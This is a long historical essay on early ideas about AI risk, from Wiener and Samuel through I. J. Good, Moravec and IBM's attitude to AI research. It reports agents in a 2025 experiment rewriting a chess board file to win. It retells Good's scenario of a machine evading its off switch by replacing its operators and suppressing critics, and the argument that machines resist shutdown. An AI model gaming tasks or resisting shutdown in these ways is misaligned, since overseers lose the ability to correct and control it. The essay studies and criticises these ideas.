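He took the same view in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay he wrote for *The New York Times*. io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts that the newspaper commissioned the essay, asked for two rewrites and never printed it. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the journalist John Markoff later described it in the *Times*. Wiener claimed that a machine can do anything that people can do clearly and intelligibly, which gave Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way* its title. Turing had said something similar in 1947 about turning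 routine work into instructions. Wiener predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if owners combined the new machines with the value that existing factories placed on human beings, so he blamed that valuation as well as the machines.

Over the next few years he became more hopeful. He began speaking to managers, and Time's *Come the Revolution* reported a dinner in Manhattan where he warned them that automatic factories might come into use too quickly. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he wrote that many managers at two large meetings had understood their obligations, and that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". The change in tone may not have been entirely his choice. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of the book, found the second edition less blunt and less political than the first, and was not surprised that a publisher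 would prefer this at the height of American anti-communism.

### Why the off switch may not help

At this stage Wiener worried more about owners and rulers than about machines escaping human control. A French friar, Father Dubarle, had reviewed *Cybernetics* and imagined a machine that could govern a state. Wiener replied that such machines were far too crude to take control of humanity, and that the danger was that people would use them to control other people. He added that large organisations could become machines too, when they used people as cogs. But he also warned that a machine that could learn would not necessarily make decisions that people would accept.

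Wiener soon had a good example in a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), written by Samuel, then at the computer company IBM. Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), describes how such a program works. The program scores each possible move by adding up weighted features of the position, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces remain. After a number of games, it works out which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins, and adjusts them.

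Wiener suggests weights of 9, 4 and 4 for command, mobility and pieces, which might change to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move gains only two points of command, while another gains three points of mobility and two of pieces. With the old weights the moves score 18 and 20, so the program chooses the second. With the new weights they score 20 and 13, so it chooses the first. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, but did not choose the new weights or the new move.

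In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, Wiener reported that programs like this could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He used them to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that people can therefore always interrupt it. Turing had made a similar reply to Hartree in 1951, but Wiener drew a conclusion about safety from the argument.

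Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine. But the machine might finish its task long before they worked out what it was doing, and their criticism would then come too late. Similarly, a driver may see a wall ahead but react too slowly to avoid hitting it.

Wiener addressed a gap in Turing's argument about the power switch by arguing that people might not know when to use it. He compared people who have a switch but lack timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body.

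In the first of Wiener's two examples, the owner of a bottle factory has it programmed for maximum productivity. The factory follows the program exactly and fills its warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. The owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The second concerns nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. A machine would have to learn this from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars for it to learn from experience. If the rules for winning the game left out something people cared about, such as their own country's survival, the machine might choose a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

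The bottle factory is a less convincing example than nuclear war. Human managers overproduce too, and an owner who checked his stock once a week could notice the surplus and avoid bankruptcy while keeping the program. In a nuclear war the mistake is complete within minutes and nobody can undo it, so checking afterwards is useless. Wiener's argument is strongest when machines act quickly and irreversibly towards a badly described goal. He advised anyone using such a machine to make sure its purpose was the one they really wanted, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

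He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Slaveholders want slaves to be intelligent enough to help but also obedient, and Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often controlled their less clever Roman masters.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Greek philosopher in Rome had plans of his own before anyone enslaved him, and a machine need not have any. Intelligent people can also be devoted to someone else's interests, as a good nurse is. But the comparison still applies to delegation. If a master relies on his servant's judgement because it is better than his own, he can no longer tell whether he is giving the orders. The officials in the imaginary benefits ministry had the same problem, even though their system had no wishes.

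### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He said that to think otherwise was to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

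Samuel's own checkers program had beaten him, which made this argument awkward for him to make. When Wiener brought up the defeat in 1964, he agreed that, in a sense, the designer had built all of the program's skill into it. But if Samuel had foreseen everything it would learn, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble defeating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some instruction and practice.

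The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was asking whether people could foresee and correct what it would do. Even if Samuel was right that the bottle factory has no will and only carries out its owner's instruction, the owner would still be bankrupt. Samuel also accepted that a machine could derive "subsidiary" intentions from its instructions. These intentions worried Wiener because a programmer may never have thought of them and might be horrified by them.

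An experiment with AI agents, systems that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text, tests the disagreement quite directly. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told agents to win against a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that held the game. Agents built on models that reason at length before acting often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program, for instance by rewriting the file that recorded where the pieces were. Agents built on some other models of the time did this only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

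Wiener had described almost this case in the 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He distinguished a machine's preferences, which learning can alter, from constraints its designers build in permanently. If designers did not build in the rules of chess as constraints, he wrote, a learning machine might "change without notice" from playing chess to doing something else entirely.

Samuel was right that the aim of winning came from people, and the experiment can be explained without supposing that a machine has a will. But he was wrong that a machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. Nobody had told these agents to rewrite the board, or written a rule from which a programmer could have predicted that they would. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights in such models, as Samuel's program adjusted a few, and developers cannot predict a model's behaviour by reading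 them.

The experiment supports Wiener's other claims less well. It does not show that criticism will come too late, because the researchers had plenty of time to study what the agents had done. The models that reasoned more cheated more readily, which fits his remark about intelligence and subservience. But a few models playing one game cannot establish a general law, and developers may find ways to make later models both more capable and more obedient.

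Samuel did not change his mind. In his 1981 drafts he described Wiener's later writing as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers had done. He praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, and thought this conclusion still held. In one draft he also called Wiener's assessment of the automatic factory's effect on society "still valid", but he was referring to the 1952 paper, in which Wiener expected prosperity if people put themselves before their means of production. He was not endorsing the forecast Wiener had sent to Reuther.

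### A handle and a critic

By 1964 Wiener's position had changed greatly since his offer to Reuther. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he defended the study of automata as legitimate curiosity and thought it stupid to set fixed limits on it. He condemned particular uses of machines, especially in nuclear war and for selfish profit. He also attacked "gadget worshipers", who admire machines for never answering back and hand dangerous decisions to them to avoid responsibility for those decisions.

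Wiener still worried about jobs, and wrote in the preface that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural and had become a "very vital difficulty". But in this book he gave most of his attention to keeping machines under human direction, and his proposals were mainly about design. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over when it was heading for a tree. He approved of "failsafe" devices, such as a pump that empties itself when it breaks instead of exploding, but thought they were insufficient because engineers can only make a machine fail safely in ways they have thought of.

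An objection that Wiener himself had made in 1960 also applies to the handle, which is useless to a passenger who doesn't see the tree in time. His better proposal was to keep people involved throughout the work. A translating machine, for example, could offer several versions of each sentence, and an expert translator would choose among them and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil. A medical machine could pick out signs that a doctor should consider but leave the diagnosis to the doctor. This gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the machine has finished, as long as the machine waits for them.

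Wiener accepted that waiting had drawbacks. He ended his 1960 article by rejecting the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. He favoured some restraint on particular uses of machines and on the speed at which people adopted them. He did not want to work on weapons himself, and he opposed letting machines make launch decisions or introducing automatic factories before society was ready for them. Within those limits he wanted the research to continue under human control. His idea of control changed over time. In 1947 he thought the best that scientists could do was to help a large public understand where the work was leading, and in 1949 he looked for an owner he could trust. By 1964 he was asking mainly for people who could understand and interrupt the machine while it worked.

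Not many such people would be needed. Wiener expected that an expert translator could handle "a considerably larger body of translation" with a machine's help, and that the machine might one day learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. Many of Quebec's translators now have a job much like the one he described, correcting a machine's drafts.

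## Why did I. J. Good call for building a machine that could make people redundant?

In the 1960s the British statistician Irving John Good argued that human survival depended on soon building a machine far more intelligent than any person, though he admitted that it might make the whole human race redundant. Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, but Good was prepared to build the machine first and then ask it how people should control it.

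Good worked as Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he saw machines help to win the war. The two men played chess there and discussed intelligent machines. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, infers that Good hoped a thinking machine would rescue humanity as the codebreaking machines had. Good himself said in a 1996 interview that he wrote his best-known paper on the subject after studying artificial neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on brain cells.

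### Utopia or extermination

Good first described the consequences of such a machine in December 1958, at the end of a lecture to IBM researchers that was mostly about the perceptron, an early neural network. In the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that somebody had designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

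Good treated the end of work as a simple consequence of building intelligent machines, and worried instead about the machines' aims. But such a machine could serve people in general or, as Ricardo had warned, only the few who owned it.

Good also gave a reason in the lecture for starting early. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it approached a "critical size", after which a great many excellent ones would soon appear, leaving people little time to adjust. He valued research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers because it would "lengthen the transition period".

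Such research might just as easily shorten the time people have to adapt. Suppose modestly useful machines would otherwise arrive in ten years and the critical one in twenty, leaving ten years to adapt. If research brings those dates forward to years 3 and 18, people gain five years, but if it brings them forward to years 3 and 8, they lose five. Good assumed that research would speed up the modestly useful machines more than the critical one, but gave no evidence for this.

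### Scientists take a back seat

In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-developed ideas, and contributed a chapter called *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In it he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance so quickly that "human scientists might have to take a back seat". Turing had expected experts to resist such a demotion, but Good, an expert himself, mentioned it almost in passing.

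Good expected unemployment too, because the main machines would design efficient robots to do ordinary work. The main machines would also eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation. He thought they should therefore offer political and economic advice, to make up for "the problems created by their own existence".

But unemployed workers may need more than good advice. A machine might work out an excellent way to share the income from the robots, and the robots' owners might ignore it. Good answered this only with a joke, that people would follow the machines' suggestions if these were sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, whose note follows Good's chapter in the anthology, at least proposed a policy. He considered unemployment harder than most jobs, and wanted to pay the unemployed so well that people would give up half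 their pay to work.

Good wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He thought this might lead to world government, but in his story the machines make the decisive choice without the United Nations. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

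### The intelligence explosion

Good's most famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on" building an ultraintelligent machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself. That machine would be a better designer still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The blogger lukeprog (2012) points out in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the idea in 1949, when he argued that above a certain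 level of complexity, machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which claims too much. His definition gives a good reason to expect the first improvement, but it doesn't show how large the later ones will be. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the machines are about 2.6 times as capable after ten generations. But if improvements get harder to find and the 10% gain halves with each generation, the machines never become more than about 21% more capable than the first. Yet even without an explosion, a single machine far more intelligent than anyone alive might be enough to save or endanger people.

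Good answered two objections. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that for twice the money it could probably be ultraintelligent. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to be "put out of a job". Good replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, an option that most people who fear being made redundant do not have.

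Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote Good usually leave out this condition. Good also left it out at the end of the paper, where he wrote that such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century and would be the last invention anyone need make.

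He never set out his argument for the opening sentence in full. It seems to need these steps:

1. Humanity faces dangers that it may not survive by its own intelligence.
2. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
3. That machine could design better ones, which would lead to an intelligence explosion.
4. Machines this intelligent could solve the problems that threaten humanity, as well as the new ones they create.
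5. The first machine will be docile enough to tell people how to control it.
6. Building it early exposes humanity to less danger overall than building it late or never.
7. Human survival therefore depends on building it early.

Good argued for the second and third steps. He called the fourth a possibility, writing that the machines "might" solve social problems created by "microbes and men". He treated the fifth as a condition. The reader has to supply the first and the sixth.

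### What is a megakeynes?

Good also tried to work out how much the machine would be worth. Someone had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since there was "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He clearly meant something much worse than unemployment, because he was contrasting redundancy with survival.

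Good doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, or a thousandth of a keynes, to build the machine. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so the money would seem well spent even if the project had only a one in a billion chance of success.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the machine's value is negative. Suppose that a finished machine has a probability *q* of being worth a megakeynes and otherwise does a megakeynes of harm. Its expected value is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1 megakeynes. If *q* is 0.6, the expected value is 0.2 of a megakeynes, and even a small chance of building the machine is valuable. If *q* is 0.4, the expected value is −0.2, and people would do better to spend nothing. The stakes therefore justify the project only if the machine is more likely to help than to harm. If losing humanity would be worse than a megakeynes of harm, the odds have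 to be better still.

### Would building it early make people safer?

Even if the machine would probably help, people must still decide when to build it. Suppose that war and other dangers have a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year until somebody builds the machine, which then ends those dangers. Suppose also that the machine itself has a 20% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives. If people build it after ten years, humanity has about a 72% chance of surviving. If they wait thirty years, the chance falls to 59%, so it makes sense to hurry.

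But the machine might be less dangerous if people had more time to prepare. If it carried a 50% risk when built after ten years but a 20% risk after thirty, building it early would give people a 45% chance of survival, compared with the same 59% for waiting. These figures are invented, and Good gave none of his own. But in 1959 he had wanted people to have a longer transition to adapt, which suggests he thought preparation would help.

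The machine might also fail to remove the other dangers. Barrat connects Good's opening sentence with the arms race, the Cuban Missile Crisis and other alarms of the period. Some of these connections are doubtful. He includes the assassination of President Kennedy, for example, which took place seven months after Good finished his first draft. But Good later described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War", so nuclear war was probably among the dangers he had in mind.

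If so, trying to build the machine quickly could have made war more likely. lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who predicted in 1966 that the major nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that had already done so. A government that expected its rival to finish first would have a reason to attack before the machine was ready. A single machine run by the United Nations would avoid this, but Good did not explain how the United Nations would get one before the superpowers did.

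The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, and humanity survived. This counts against Good's claim if by "early" he meant within his own timetable. It does not prove that the danger was small, since humanity could have been lucky.

### Asking the machine how to control it

Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it is close to circular, because people who can rely on the machine to answer honestly already have a good deal of control over it. If they can't rely on it, its advice may be a way of escaping their control, and they can't find out whether it is honest by asking it.

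Good's idea is partly defensible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can test the combination of a safe, even if only an expert could have worked it out. Similarly, a machine might supply a mathematical proof that its successor would never take some dangerous action, and people could check each step without trusting the machine. But they would still have to decide whether the proof covered everything that mattered. And much of the advice they needed would be about whom to employ and what to connect the machine to, and they might discover a mistake in that advice only after acting on it.

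Good described how such advice could go wrong. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and emphasised both its promise and its dangers. lukeprog reproduces a passage in which Good rejects the suggestion, which Turing had made in passing, that people could simply switch off the power. Good thought that a machine could defeat the plan in stages:

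1. It recommends who should operate it, and recommends paying them well.
2. It chooses older men, who "would not be worried about losing their jobs".
3. It replaces these operators with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary imprisoned or executed.

In this story, people lose control of the machine when its operators lose their jobs, because only the operators can turn off the power. The machine also avoids choosing operators who fear redundancy, presumably because they might object while they still could. Turing had laughed at experts who clung to their jobs, but in Good's example a few such operators would have been a useful safeguard.

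The story weakens Good's earlier proposal, because he had made humanity's safety depend on taking the machine's advice, and the machine in the story at first gets its way by giving advice. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. Later researchers gave a more general reason not to assume that machines will be docile. As *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts, a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

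Good wanted somebody to start an association to deal with these dangers. He argued that the effects of an ultraintelligent machine would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them, even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, two years after the date he had once guessed for the machine's arrival.

Yet he never quite gave up the idea of building the machine first and asking it for guidance afterwards. In a 1982 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good observed that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and wondered whether people needed the solutions before they could design an ethical machine. He would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine and asking it. This has the same difficulty as asking the machine how to control it, since people would be relying on its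 ethical judgement before they knew whether that judgement was sound.

### Redundant, and then extinct

In 1970 Good also considered what would happen if machines took over and people "became redundant and ultimately extinct". He thought the machines' society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but that it would apparently be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest. If machines could not be conscious, the result would be a "zombie world".

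He then compared this world with societies in which most people lived in misery while a few enjoyed luxury. He thought such societies had negative value while they were in that condition, so a world without conscious beings, which would have a value of zero, would be preferable.

The arithmetic is correct if the only alternative is permanent misery. But a miserable society can improve, and extinction would rule that out, so the comparison leaves out most of what people would lose. It also depends on the machines feeling nothing, although in 1965 Good had asked whether a machine could feel pain. If the machines could feel, their suffering might make their world worse than zero, or their enjoyment might keep it from being pointless.

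### Going ahead despite the threat

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was an early sceptic of Good's optimism. In *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, 1968), he quoted Good as saying that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire", but that fire had once helped people to "keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He still looked forward to the machines, and thought governments should prepare for "full unemployment" instead of trying to provide full employment.

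In a passage from *The Ignorance Explosion* that lukeprog quotes, Julius Lukasiewicz (1974) wrote that human survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or the machine may "take over and render the human race redundant". Good had written that survival "depends" on it. Lukasiewicz was more cautious because he doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict what such a machine would do, and this doubt applies equally to both predictions. Good himself had written that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", so it is hard to see how he knew that people needed it to survive.

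The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines were a threat and still recommended building them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which lukeprog also quotes, he wrote that such machines "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competing with us. But he thought there was "very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that a disaster such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or an invasion from space would come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would be better able to deal with it. Since larger disasters are rarer, he thought a culture that grew fast enough had "a finite chance of surviving forever".

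This last claim is mathematically sound. A culture that faces a 10% risk of destruction every century will almost certainly perish eventually, and its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about 0.5%. But if the risk halves every century, to 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

Moravec's examples give less support to rushing. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and large asteroids very seldom hit the Earth, so waiting another fifty years to make the machines safer would add little to either risk. Viruses are a more urgent threat, as nuclear war was for Good. Moravec also hoped to save "our culture", whereas Good wrote of the survival of "man". Machines might carry on our culture after the last human being had died, so Moravec's argument would give little comfort to people who fear being made redundant.

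### From "survival" to "extinction"

Near the end of his life, Good seems to have changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for engineers, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. In the note, which Barrat quotes, Good wrote in the third person that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper. He believed that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings.

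The only written evidence for this is a note that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death in 2009. Before she found it, she had already told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, so her memory provides some support too. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the opening of his paper with the word "survival" unchanged, but a reprint is weak evidence of what he believed by then.

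It is therefore reasonable to accept that Good wrote the note, but not to draw strong conclusions from it, because he wrote "suspects", in a playful piece, and gave only a brief reason. Barrat exaggerates when he calls the change in Good's view a U-turn, since Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959, redundancy in 1965 and extinction in 1970. Good had always thought the machine might be a disaster, and by 1998 he considered that likely. He had also lost his earlier hope that the rival powers, or their machines, would reach an agreement.

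Butler's scholar in *Erewhon* had also worried about competition, but he thought a whole country could give up machines together. Good, who had once proposed putting the machine under the United Nations, no longer thought anyone could stop it from taking over.

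## Did fear of thinking machines slow early AI research?

In 1960 Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, complained in a paper called "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" that hostility to intelligent machines was inhibiting research on them. RAND was a think tank that the US Air Force had set up after the Second World War, and one of the first AI programs ran on its computer. The anthology *Computers and Thought* reprinted Armer's paper in 1963.

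The fear certainly affected how people described computers. It may also have helped turn IBM, then the leading computer company, against AI around 1960. But it probably did little to slow American research as a whole, because military funding soon exceeded whatever IBM withdrew.

### Two names for one machine

Armer attributed part of the hostility to people seeing machines as rivals. He quoted a letter to RAND whose writer felt threatened by the phrase "intelligent machine" but not by "problem solver".

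"Problem solver" and "intelligent machine" could describe the same program. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran a program called the General Problem Solver, which worked through puzzles the way a person would. Calling such a program a "problem solver" makes it sound like a tool, while "intelligent machine" makes it sound like a competitor. The letter writer was apparently worried about status, since a change of name would not help anyone whose job the program could do.

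Some researchers chose milder names. At the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which launched AI as a field, Newell and Simon spoke of "complex information processing". The mathematician John McCarthy, who organised the workshop, preferred a blunter name. He had earlier helped to collect a volume of papers on automata, hoping for contributions about machine intelligence, but got only one or two. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that he had to call the workshop something, "so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence'".

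The name "artificial intelligence" did not stop John McCarthy from raising money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), two Rockefeller Foundation officials were sceptical of his plan at first. One of them pressed him to invite a wider range of people, and the foundation then paid $7,500. Their response suggests doubt that the project would work but gives no hint that they feared its success.

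Armer's letter writer is good evidence that some people disliked the idea of intelligent machines. Armer also cited a letter by Roger MacGowan that *Science* had printed in 1960. But to show that hostility slowed research, he needed stronger evidence, such as a sponsor who refused a grant because of it. The experience of his own employer, RAND, fits poorly with his argument, because the Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, the program with which Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw proved theorems in logic in 1956.

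Hostility might still have harmed the research in ways that left little trace. A student might have picked a safer subject, or an engineer might have decided not to ask for money. Armer was well placed to hear of such cases, though he also worked for an institution that wanted the research to continue.

### "Only what it is told"

The usual reassurance was that a computer can do only what somebody tells it to do. This is true in the narrow sense that a computer carries out the instructions in its program. But people who offered this reassurance wanted their listeners to conclude that machines would never surpass their makers and that people would stay in charge. Samuel had defended a philosophical version of the claim against Wiener, and he was soon offering it to business readers.

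In October 1964 *Fortune* ran a long article on AI, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). It opens with the fears that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become so clever that most people would be humiliatingly inferior to them, and that people would leave important moral and social decisions to them. Samuel, by then a consultant to IBM's director of research, supplied much of the reassurance about the second fear. He now added to his earlier claim against Wiener, arguing that showing a machine how to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have. Better machines would therefore require people who understood still more, he reasoned, so people would remain superior.

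Samuel kept to this argument while making bold forecasts. He thought that in about twenty years businessmen might discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. He also expected people to write programs that would instruct one machine to design a more powerful one.

The claim about understanding is doubtful. Samuel said his own checkers program beat him because it had a perfect memory and great speed and accuracy, not because it had knowledge beyond human reach. He may be right about the source of its skill, but an employer who wanted to win checkers games would use the program whether it won by insight or by speed.

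The slogan also doesn't answer the fear of unemployment. If an insurance company programs a computer to calculate premiums, the clerks who used to do the sums become redundant precisely because the machine follows its instructions. The slogan reassured managers, who gave the orders and bought the computers. To address unemployment, Burck needed a separate argument, that computers would keep the American economy growing, which is a version of the productivity effect.

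Even managers had some reason to be uneasy. Burck describes how Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied the steps an investment trust officer took to choose securities, and turned them into a program. In several tests it predicted the officer's choices with great accuracy, down to the names and the number of shares. The program did only what Clarkson had told it to do, but his instructions covered how to do the officer's job. Turing had this sort of thing in mind in 1947 when he said that the masters were liable to be replaced.

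Samuel allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of the people who built it, an apparent exception to his rule. He thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that copying all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection.

This published estimate is nearly 100 million times too high. Burck says the brain has 10 billion cells, each connected to 100 others on average. The cells would cost $500 million and the trillion connections $10 billion, for a total of about $10.5 billion. Samuel's confidence did not depend on the price, since nobody in 1964 knew how to wire such a machine, but readers had no good reason to find the price comforting.

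### Why did IBM lose interest?

The best-known example of fear holding back AI is IBM, though some parts of the story are much better supported than others. In the usual story, IBM did pioneering work on AI in the 1950s, its customers became afraid that machines might replace them, and the company dropped the research and sent its salesmen to reassure them.

IBM's early support is well established. Nathaniel Rochester, chief designer of the IBM 701, joined McCarthy in proposing the Dartmouth workshop. At the workshop, the mathematician Marvin Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should look at a diagram first and try to prove only what was true in it. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that Rochester liked the idea, assigned Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD, to work on it at IBM, and hired McCarthy as a consultant.

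IBM's managers also probably changed their minds. The National Research Council reports that the company's interest cooled, and that an internal report of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI". But the Council gives no source for this and no motive for the managers, and it acknowledges making little use of original records.

The evidence that fear motivated the change is weaker. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI gives two reasons for it. Shareholders had read about IBM's game-playing and theorem-proving programs and wanted to know why the company was spending research money on frivolous things, and the marketing staff had noticed that talk of "electronic brains" frightened customers. Both reasons are plausible, but only the second involves fear of machines, and the marketing staff's impression that customers were nervous does not show that IBM lost any orders.

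The closest thing to first-hand testimony comes from Samuel, who worked at IBM and had a good chance of knowing. McCorduck (2019) recalls in *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her decades among AI researchers, that she first heard the story from him. In his version, Thomas J. Watson Sr., who ran IBM for some forty years, worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare away customers. But the story is about how Watson feared customers would feel, and McCorduck wrote it down long afterwards.

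The dates are also a problem, because Watson died in June 1956, just as the Dartmouth workshop was getting under way, and so cannot have ordered or approved a report written around 1960. He might have set a policy that outlived him, or people might have credited him with a worry that belonged to his son, who succeeded him. According to a later textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel hoped that a checkers champion would be good publicity for IBM, but the elder Watson wanted to avoid the image of a menacing "IBM thinking machine".

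In a later, more elaborate version of the story, Rozek (2014) wrote in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column for users of IBM computers, that orders for the IBM 701 dried up after people at the Dartmouth workshop announced that machines would do any human work within twenty years. This version is best ignored, because IBM had already replaced the 701 with the 704 by the time of the workshop, and the prediction comes from a book that Simon published in 1965.

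There is some evidence that IBM used the slogan to reassure people, but most of it dates from much later. McCorduck remembers full-page IBM advertisements from about 1981 telling the public that computers were only big dumb machines that could never think. A company does not usually pay for such advertisements unless it believes the public is uneasy. The advertisements are weak evidence of what IBM's salesmen were doing in 1960, but Samuel's remarks in *Fortune* suggest that people connected with the company were already using the argument a few years later.

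Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, gave McCorduck another explanation at a party in 1983. He said the company had no bias against AI, but admitted that until a few years earlier it had not seen much potential in programs that reason with symbols, the approach that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made popular. Gomory had a reason to be defensive, since McCorduck had just co-written a book that criticised IBM for its aversion to AI. But doubts about the research could also explain the 1960 report, without customers' fear playing any part.

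IBM never gave up AI altogether, either. The National Research Council notes that work on checkers and chess continued, and credits the company's researchers with large contributions to speech recognition. IBM's company history page *The games that helped AI evolve* describes its work on games throughout the second half of the twentieth century. McCorduck came to agree with Gomory, and concluded that IBM had taken AI seriously "despite years of advertising to the contrary".

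In Washington that spring, a legislative assistant had also told her that IBM approved of heavy government spending on a new generation of computers, provided that nobody called them AI machines. This is second-hand gossip, but it fits the other evidence quite well, and it suggests that IBM, like the person who wrote to RAND, objected more to the name than to the machines themselves.

### A rival that was behind

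Armer thought revulsion at "giant brains" had already caused the Soviet Union to lag in computing. He concluded that competition with the Soviet Union required more American research.

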